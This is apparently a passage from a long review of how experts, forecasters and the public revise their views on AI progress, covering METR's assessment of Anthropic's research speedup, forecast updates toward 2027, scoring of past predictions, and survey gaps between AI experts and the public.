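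After reading, the experts were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant, and very different passages produced similar responses. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. If their ratings before and after had a correlation of 0.7, one passage would have had to shift ratings by about 0.8 points more than another for the survey to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would probably have detected a shift of 0.3 points across all 87, though. So the survey is decent evidence that a few minutes' reading doesn't change experts' views much, but poor evidence that the passages were equally persuasive.

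Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the other experts. But people who already worry about AI probably read more about it. The random readings were the only direct test of whether reading the arguments changes minds, and they had very little effect.

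About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and those interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. Most of the statements concerned risk more than capability. Safety researchers and academics seemed to disagree widely about whether existing methods can produce AGI, with average ratings of 3.57 and 2.40, but the safety researchers' averages probably come from about seven people, since they are all multiples of one-seventh.

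Experts may have good reason to keep their views after a short reading. An expert who already knows the argument learns nothing from reading it again, and one who doesn't may want more than a page before changing her mind. One respondent objected to a passage that extended a trend into the future, because the trend might level off. This was a fair objection that only later results could answer. Field notes that an earlier survey found that the release of ChatGPT significantly affected how researchers saw progress towards human-level AI.

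### Karpathy's change of view

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, changed his mind about coding agents while using them. According to the blog post *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened*, he publicly called the hype about them exaggerated in October 2025. In late January 2026, he wrote that agents had "crossed some kind of threshold of coherence around December 2025". He went from writing 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write 80% of it in December.

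These percentages measure reliance, which Karpathy could observe directly. He explains the change by a threshold, but steady improvement could also explain it. In the earlier example of output that takes 20 minutes to check, an improvement from 60% to 75% would take the agent past the 67% threshold and reverse a developer's habits, even though nothing special happened to the agent at that point.

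Karpathy was probably responding to a real improvement. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November, and METR estimated its time horizon at about five hours, the longest it had measured so far. Others noticed a change at the same time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a sudden improvement since December, though he had a commercial interest in saying so.

Karpathy could revise his view within weeks because he was still using agents when they improved. A developer who gave up on them in October would not have experienced that improvement. A rapid change of mind can also follow a long period of correct scepticism, and Karpathy's October remark may have been right about the agents available then.

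### The same proofs, different conclusions

Experts have less room to disagree about what an AI has done in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof, but they can still disagree about what it will do next. In autumn 2026, AI systems proved a series of long-open conjectures in theoretical computer science. They did not settle the best-known one, P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nearly all specialists think the answer is no (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

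On 25 November, Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that, for the first time, he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Lance Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026) he stood by an old prediction that no person or machine would prove it in his lifetime. He sees no good approach to the problem.

Both had seen the same proofs, so their disagreement is probably about whether P versus NP resembles the problems that AI has solved. If those problems were hard mainly because nobody had worked through enough combinations of known ideas, then AI's success with them is little evidence about a problem that needs a new idea. If some of them also seemed to lack any good approach until AI found one, Fortnow's reason is weaker. Researchers could investigate this by asking specialists how solvable each problem had seemed before AI solved it, ideally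 using what they wrote at the time.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can't look inside an AI company the way they can read a proof, so they have to rely on people who can. METR published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

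METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
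| Anthropic's models on its index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make its later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without the unreleased models, Anthropic's results would fit a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

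METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this figure was uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

The news agency AP (2026) left out some of the detail behind METR's figure when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had compared progress on well-specified tasks over the past year with the average over the preceding 19 months. It is uncertain how closely progress on such tasks tracks broader ability.

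### Updating on evidence one can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public from METR's assessment, and it redacted most of METR's best evidence to avoid helping competitors. For example, readers can't see METR's estimates of progress in algorithms or its details of what might slow research down. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause are also redacted. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the full version.

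A reader can still treat METR's verdict as evidence. Its weight depends on how much more likely METR was to reach that verdict if it was true than if it was false. For example, a reader might think there is a 30% chance that progress at Anthropic has sped up a lot, and that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had and 20% of the time if it hadn't. METR's report should then raise her estimate to 63%. If she thinks METR would report a doubling 40% of the time even without a large speedup, her estimate should rise only to 46%.

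METR's record suggests it would have reported a different conclusion if the evidence had supported one. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other criticisms, METR said Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size and framing. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that July's models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

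METR also disagreed with how Anthropic described its research speedup from AI. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR probably would not have raised this if it wanted only to please Anthropic.

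METR's ties to AI companies are also a reason for caution. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for its work, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

 

METR saw the evidence that redactions hide from the public, and could state its main conclusions freely. But however honest METR was, its conclusions could not reflect any data that Anthropic declined to provide. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR worked from records and interviews, without requesting or receiving access to the unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had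 reached any conclusion on it.

Readers can easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who changes her mind after seeing the 1.9 on Anthropic's index, and again after reading METR's conclusion of "about twice", has used the index two times, because METR's conclusion already includes it. Only the redacted evidence could justify the second change, and she can't tell how much it adds. Commentary on the assessment carries the same risk. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) relies partly on Cotra's reading of METR, so a reader who finds all three alarming is still relying mostly on one source.

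Evidence from outside the company can help a little. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four public measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it hadn't used. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared in 2024. That acceleration mostly happened during the period METR used as its baseline, so it doesn't confirm a further doubling since October 2025.

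### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

The assessment changed forecasters' views so much partly because, as Cotra argues, doubling overall progress seems to require making researchers much more than twice as fast.

1. AI improves because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration.
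2. If algorithms used to provide a share *s* of progress, and overall progress is now *A* times as fast, algorithms must be improving 1 + (*A* − 1)/*s* times as fast. For a doubling, this is 3 times if *s* is a half and 2.5 times if *s* is two thirds. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.
3. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
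4. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess is about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speedup from AI at about 12 times, which fits surprisingly well. But the estimate is weak support, because technical workers' estimates of how much AI helps them have often looked too high, and METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in May.

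The result is also very sensitive to the first number. If *s* is a half, the third step gives a labour speedup of about 2.6 times when progress is 1.3 times as fast, and 25 times when progress is 3 times as fast. METR would not be surprised by either. "About ten times" is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, but the assessment supports almost anything from AI being a useful assistant to AI having transformed the company.

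Some forecasters had said in advance what would change their minds. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described a fourfold speedup of everything employees do as very unlikely, but its full title included a commitment to "radically shorten" timelines if the speedup proved real. Cotra's estimate in November was more than twice that. Stating the condition beforehand makes it harder for forecasters to explain the evidence away later, and harder for critics to call the change of mind a panic.

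### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI comes to automate AI research. It revised its forecasts five days after METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

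In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. By 10 November, all of the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change.

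They used several methods, which gave these dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
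| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods give similar dates, but they share much of their evidence. Two rely on METR's estimate or the trend behind it, and others use figures from Anthropic or its staff. If Anthropic's situation is less dramatic than it looks, several of these dates would move later together.

Lifland and colleagues take METR's findings to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their model had given this less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. When something so unlikely seems to have happened, the measurement may be wrong. If METR would report a figure like this 60% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it wasn't, someone who really started at 4% should go up only to 20%. Reaching 50% would take a report that was 24 times as likely if the claim was true as if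 it was false.

The forecasters can defend a larger change if they also doubted their model, and they discuss several ways it could have gone wrong. But that doubt makes the February 2027 date hard to interpret, because the date comes from the few runs in which the old model happened to match METR's estimate. Keeping only the most extreme runs of a flawed model may not make it reliable. The date also moves later when the model has to match a slower pace in May. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and asked readers to point out mistakes.

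### A strong update and a moderate one

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes becoming much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research. Davidson became only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, an outcome often called an intelligence explosion.

An intelligence explosion needs a loop in which better AI does more research, and more research produces better AI. Davidson looks at each link.

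- Better AI now seems to provide much more research labour than he had thought.
- Extra labour has sped up progress without a matching increase in computing power. This counts against the view that progress can never outpace the supply of computing power, but a shortage of it could still slow research later on.
- A given amount of research seems to produce slightly more progress than he had thought, partly because new training methods made progress easier.

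A smaller update on one of these links requires a larger update on another. If AI contributed less to the acceleration than METR believes, something else must have made progress easier, which calls for a larger update on the last link. Anyone who accepts that progress doubled has to change their mind about at least one of the links.

This is a better way to use testimony than moving every forecast forward. METR reported directly on the current pace, so its report is strong evidence about how close automation is. It said much less about whether the loop would strengthen after automation. But even Davidson's argument relies partly on evidence that readers can't see. For example, he treats METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks as favouring continued progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

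### Whether the update came too late

Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly after METR's assessment and was surprised that others changed theirs a lot. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he argues that many forecasters were making updates they should have made earlier, and asks what they had expected METR to find.

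Evidence that a person fully expects shouldn't change her mind, because she should already have allowed for it. If she gives a claim a 30% chance and is 90% sure that a report will support it, the report can raise her estimate to 33% at most (30 divided by 90). So anyone who made a large update must have thought METR was fairly unlikely to find a doubling. Some people clearly thought so. Mowshowitz cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

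Whether that expectation was unreasonable depends on when he formed it. Early in 2026, Understanding AI wrote that nobody could tell whether the apparent recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, because METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough for the best models. Later evidence was stronger but still ambiguous. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. By early autumn, Anthropic was publishing estimates of a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Mowshowitz's criticism is therefore fair if someone still expected almost no speedup in October, but much less so if they expected none in February.

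It was also reasonable, to some extent, to wait for METR. An AI company gains from looking far ahead of its rivals, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. But it had also promised extra precautions if progress doubled because of AI, which gave it a reason to report a figure below two. Outsiders couldn't easily tell which incentive was stronger, so a statement from METR, which had less at stake, was useful evidence even when it repeated what the company had said.

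Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now going too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, below the AI Futures Project's forecasts, although he had been alarmed for longer.

### Scoring the forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests, were among those who underestimated the results most. AI experts came closer but still predicted too little progress, while company leaders predicted slightly too much. Todd himself had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would reach 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

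Scores on a benchmark can rise very quickly once models can do its typical problems. A forecaster whose timing is only moderately wrong can therefore miss the score on a given date by as much as 62 percentage points. Knowing how many months early the models reached 32% would be more informative.

Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. This miss was easier to avoid because revenue growth had been speeding up, so expecting it to slow soon went against the trend. Todd had calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

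Still, these questions are not independent tests, because benchmark scores, revenue and time horizons all depend on how fast AI improves. One unexpectedly fast period can make the same person's forecasts too low on all of them. Company leaders usually predict rapid progress, which may be why they forecast well in a period when progress was rapid, and their record would look worse after a slow year.

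How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is scored. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reviewed arguments for expecting very fast progress that year. Those arguments implied that the best models might already have a time horizon of 8 hours. Progress had instead been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. Someone scoring forecasts that month could have concluded that the boldest ones were too high.

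One way to look for slow updating, without relying on one good or bad year, is to check whether a forecaster keeps revising in the same direction. A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, since she could make that revision now. If she keeps revising towards faster progress, she is probably moving too little each time. Greenblatt doesn't fit this pattern very well, because he took seriously a scenario that proved too fast in 2025 and then expected too small a speedup in 2026. The AI Futures Project doesn't fit it very well either, because it moved its forecasts beyond 2027 before moving them back.

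Cotra fits it better, and titled her March post "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)". But in January she had forecast a range as well as a single number, with a 20% chance that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. METR's November figure falls inside that range, so it isn't clear that she had been too slow.

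Researchers as a whole seem to have been slower than these forecasters to revise their views. Field cites two large surveys in which the median dates for AI surpassing or matching people were 2061 and 2060. Nobody can check those forecasts yet, and Field warns that such surveys go out of date within a few years and depend on how they define human-level AI. But dates that late are hard to reconcile with what AI did in 2026, unless most researchers meant something much more demanding than automating their own work.

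Experts have also overestimated AI. In METR's 2025 trial, economists and machine learning researchers expected AI to make experienced developers much faster, but it made them slower. These experts overestimated how much a tool would help people in a familiar job, while many forecasters underestimated how quickly the tools would improve. The same person could easily make both errors, so evidence that experts underestimate AI's progress is no reason to raise every estimate of its usefulness.

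## Where the public and AI experts differ about AI

AI experts disagree with one another about the pace of progress, but in polls most of them are more enthusiastic about AI than the general public and less afraid of it. This might mean that the public ignores them, but that depends on what exactly the two groups disagree about. Polls mix four kinds of belief:

- what AI can do now
- what it will do, and when
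- whether it is dangerous
- whether it is welcome.

These beliefs don't always go together. A taxi driver may think self-driving cars already drive better than she does, expect them in her city within five years, consider them safe, and still hate the idea. If a pollster asks whether AI will be good for the country, she and a neighbour who thinks AI is useless and always will be both say no.

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared the views of 5,410 US adults with those of 1,013 AI experts for the polling organisation Pew Research Center. The adults belong to a randomly recruited panel, and Pew weighted their answers to match the population. The experts had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences, and their answers represent only those who replied. Pew ran both surveys between August and October 2024,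 so the answers are about much weaker AI than today's.

| Kind of belief | Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can do now | AI would drive people better than professional drivers | 51% | 19% |
| Can do now | AI would write songs better than songwriters | 16% | 14% |
| Will do | AI will lead to fewer jobs within 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Will do | AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
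| Dangerous | AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |
| Welcome | More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |

In Pew's most quoted result, 56% of experts and 17% of the public expect AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. This result doesn't fit any one row of the table, because people's answers depend on both what they think AI will do and whether they want it.

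The public rates AI's present abilities lower than experts do but expects AI to eliminate more jobs. These views are compatible because an employer can replace a worker with a cheaper machine that does the job worse, and AI could improve over the next 20 years. Given both views, we can't say that the public simply underestimates or overestimates AI.

### What AI can do now

Few members of the public thought AI would do better than professionals at any of the tasks Pew listed, with shares ranging from 10% for parole decisions to 26% for medical diagnoses. The 26% excludes people who thought AI would do as well as a doctor, because "about the same" was a separate answer. Some of the gap between the public and AI experts also comes from people who had no opinion. On customer service, for example, 16% of the public and 4% of experts weren't sure who would do better.

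The two groups had very different experience with chatbots. Nearly all the experts (98%) had used one, compared with a third of the public. Among those who had, 61% of experts and 33% of the public found it extremely or very helpful. This could be because experts are better at using chatbots, or because their work, which often involves code, suits chatbots better. Pew didn't compare anyone's answers with measured performance, so we can't tell from the gap which group was right.

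A more recent survey, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), covered 2,519 US adults in October 2025. About half (48.8%) agreed that generative AI can produce reliable content, but only 25.6% thought it could tell true from false, and 22.3% thought it could make the right decisions without supervision. Just over half (53.3%) had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. The survey had no expert group, and experts might well have given the same answers.

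Some apparent disagreements about AI's abilities are really about what words mean. In 2025, Loakman and Lin asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether AI can be creative (*Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 2026). Among practitioners, 32% strongly believed that it can't, compared with 74% of the public. A practitioner who calls any new combination of ideas creative could agree with a novelist about everything a model can write, but disagree about whether the model is creative. The participants were volunteers, many recruited through university mailing lists and social media, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

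### What AI will do, and when

For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in Germany and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany, about 71 things AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of them for likelihood, risk, usefulness and overall value. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

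| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood: experts / public | Risk: experts / public | Value: experts / public |
|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | 60 / 69 | −11 / 36 | 50 / 4 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 / 18 | 16 / 49 | −4 / −22 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 3 / −34 |
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |
| Average of all 71 | 25 / 13 | 19 / 35 | −4 / −20 |

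On average, the experts thought the developments were more likely and less risky than the public did. But the public thought several of the most impressive ones were more likely than the experts did, such as AI becoming more intelligent than humans, learning faster than they do, and writing scientific articles by itself. The two groups roughly agreed about what will happen with self-driving cars but disagreed about whether it is safe and desirable.

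The German experts were also more likely than the public to expect AI to destroy many jobs, whereas Pew's experts were less likely than the public to expect fewer jobs. This is probably because the questions differ. Someone who expects the economy to lose many jobs to AI but gain as many new ones would agree with the German statement but not with Pew's.

The experts' average ratings varied more from one development to the next than the public's did. Brauner and colleagues take this as a sign that experts make finer distinctions. They may be right, but the variation isn't evidence that experts disagree more among themselves, and two other factors could explain part of it. Only about 25 experts rated each development, compared with about 230 members of the public, so an expert average can easily be ten points off by chance. Some members of the public may also have answered carelessly, even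 though the researchers had removed people who failed an attention check, and careless answers pull averages towards zero. It is hard to explain otherwise why the public rated the destruction of humanity at only −43.

The Swedish public seems to expect less dramatic change, except in medicine. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza sent a survey to a random sample of Swedes in 2024, and 1,026 of them (25%) answered.

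| AI will lead to … | Share who agree |
|---|---|
| major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% |
| a major increase in unemployment | 40.9% |
| a major improvement in living standards | 40.3% |
| a major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% |
| superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% |
| machines that can do all jobs as well as humans | 28.4% |

People expected the medical breakthroughs within six to ten years, but thought machines able to do every job were more than 20 years away. More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that match people at every job. Those answers are compatible, since a machine could outwit everyone and still be unable to do physical jobs such as plumbing, but some respondents probably hadn't thought about how the two predictions relate.

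The clearest difference in timing comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute asked when AI would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

However, all three groups gave similar answers about the near future. They expected the 80% time horizon to reach between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours in April. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. Going from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so the public's two medians imply that the horizon would double within eight months and then take about seven years to double again. The experts' medians imply about three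 years for that second doubling. The two medians may come from different people, so perhaps nobody holds exactly this view, but they suggest that people expect progress to slow sharply more than a year ahead, and that experts expect a smaller slowdown. For comparison, METR's November doubling time for the 50% horizon was 3.6 months.

### Whether AI is dangerous

Experts are as worried as the public about some AI risks. In Pew's surveys, 70% of experts and 66% of the public were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. More than half of each group worried that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much. The two groups differed much more about job losses, which highly concerned 56% of the public and 25% of experts.

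Brauner and colleagues suggest that experts also give risk less weight when they decide whether a development is good or bad. They estimated how each group's ratings of value depend on its ratings of risk and benefit. With all ratings between −1 and 1, the results were

experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

The public puts almost twice as much weight on risk as experts do, but this hardly affects the average gap in value. Putting the public's average risk (0.347) and benefit (−0.052) into the experts' formula gives −0.20, the same result as the public's own formula. The public therefore has a lower opinion of these developments almost entirely because it sees more risk and less benefit in them. This makes it more plausible that information could narrow the gap, though people's views of risk and benefit may themselves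 depend on how they feel about AI.

Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily make people less worried. Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted the Swedes into optimists (47%), sceptics who expected AI to do little good or harm (11%), and an ambivalent group (42%). Most of the ambivalent group expected medical breakthroughs, and about two thirds expected superintelligence beyond human control. People who said they knew a lot about AI were more likely to be optimists than sceptics, but not significantly more likely to be optimists than ambivalent. So people who feel well informed tend to expect AI to have large effects, but many expect some of those effects to be frightening.

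### Whether AI is welcome

People can consider AI dangerous and still support research that involves it. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 48.6% of US adults rated AI's risk to society in the top two of five categories, and only 25.5% rated its benefit that high. Yet 61.2% supported research involving AI.

Pew's gap in enthusiasm is partly a difference between men and women. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive impact on the country. For these figures to average 56%, about three quarters of the experts must have been men. With equal numbers of each, the share would be about 50%, and the gap with the public would shrink from 39 points to 33. Commercial interest explains even less of it, because 55% of university experts expected a positive impact, compared with 63% of those at private companies. (University researchers may have other reasons to favour AI, such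 as having chosen to spend their careers on it.)

The gap looks much smaller in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, where 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact over 20 years. The expert figure is almost the same as Pew's, but the public figure is far higher. The institute's public panel consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier studies, and weighting by age or education can't correct for that, so the higher figure doesn't show that the public warmed to AI between the two surveys. In Pew's own surveys, the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed after reaching about half in 2023. It was 51% in August 2024 and, according to the news site AIgazine, 50% in 2025.

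A survey about consciousness gives the best evidence that AI researchers and the public can differ in what they want without differing in what they expect. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 when AI would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view.

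| Median chance that AI has subjective experience | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |

Overall, the two groups' forecasts of the date did not differ significantly, although the public thought it more likely that this would never happen. Their views on policy were much further apart. 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17% of researchers, and 66% of the public wanted regulation immediately, compared with 41% of researchers. Convincing the public of the researchers' forecasts would do little to close the policy gap, since the forecasts are already so similar.

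The public and researchers both gave 2050 as the median year by which the chance would reach 50%. This isn't evidence that the public got its forecasts from researchers, because people who have no idea when something will happen tend to choose round numbers.

### Trust in AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used national surveys of US adults to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. People rated each group on 13 items from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable.

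| Item | AI scientists (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) | Scientists in general (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |

AI scientists had the lowest overall ratings. Walter and colleagues attribute this mainly to the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences, the item on which AI scientists scored worst. But AI scientists trailed scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52), so the public's doubts seem to go beyond unintended consequences.

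The difference was smallest among these four items for competence, on which AI scientists scored well above the midpoint. Someone who considers AI scientists competent but doubts their values might reasonably believe them about what a model can do, but ignore their views on whether that is good.

Ratings of AI scientists didn't improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, although people became much more familiar with AI. The ratings also depend little on politics, so partisan distrust of science doesn't fully explain distrust of AI scientists. In 2025, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with a gap of 1.32 points for climate scientists in 2023.

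The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024) asked about "scientists working on artificial intelligence", but it isn't clear whom people had in mind. They could have been thinking of a university professor or an employee of OpenAI. Experts themselves differed by employer in Pew's survey, where 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies.

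### Why a gap doesn't rule out influence

The gaps in Pew's surveys are good evidence that the public doesn't simply adopt the average expert's opinion. They are too large to be due to chance, and public enthusiasm for AI hasn't risen even though experts have long been more positive. But people can be influenced by experts without agreeing with them, and the gaps don't show how much influence experts have. Suppose that only 4% of the public would expect AI to have a positive impact if nobody had ever heard from an expert, and that hearing from experts closed a quarter of the distance to the experts' 56%. The public figure would then be 17%, which is what Pew found. Pew would have found the same figure if experts had never changed anyone's mind and 17% had expected a positive impact all along.

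Experts' influence could even widen the gap, because people don't hear from a random sample of experts. Only 20% of the experts Pew surveyed thought AI was likely to cause major harm, but a television debate may give such an expert half the time. A viewer who trusts both guests equally will come away thinking expert opinion is evenly split, and may worry more than the average expert does. Brauner and colleagues cite Neri and Cozman's argument that public fear of existential risk comes more from what experts say than from actual incidents.

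The experts with the largest audiences are also unusual in how soon they expect superintelligence. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. Someone who believed those leaders would expect faster progress than most experts do. The public in the 2026 survey expected slower progress, so it doesn't seem to have adopted the leaders' timing, though it may still have been influenced by their warnings.

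People may also hear experts disagree and reasonably keep their existing views. In the same panel, about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If one expert predicts upheaval within three years and another predicts very little change in 20, a listener can tell that the question is hard but not whether to expect more or less change than before.

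Some people may discount what experts say about AI because experts stand to gain from it. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts thought AI was more likely to benefit them personally than to harm them, compared with 24% of the public. Both groups could be right, because AI may well benefit the people who build it and harm those whose work it replaces. An office worker therefore can't assume she will benefit just because most experts expect to.

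People may also be wrong about what experts think. Dreksler and colleagues asked each group to guess both groups' forecasts, and both tended to guess earlier dates than the actual medians. In one version of the question, both were accurate about their own group, which suggests that their errors there were about the other group. If the public believes that researchers expect conscious AI sooner than researchers do, it could be deferring to an opinion that researchers don't hold.

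Tracking opinions over time gives only limited evidence of whether the public follows experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in mid-2025 and spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap widened slightly. The public may have been slowly following the experts, reacting to the same news, or not changing its views at all. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to show expert opinion to some randomly chosen people and not to others.

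## Whether hearing expert opinion changes what the public believes

The argument that experts shape what the public thinks AI can do has four premises.

1. People come across experts' views about AI's capabilities.
2. They can tell roughly how far experts agree.
3. They trust the experts enough to treat those views as evidence.
4. They then change their own view of what AI can do.

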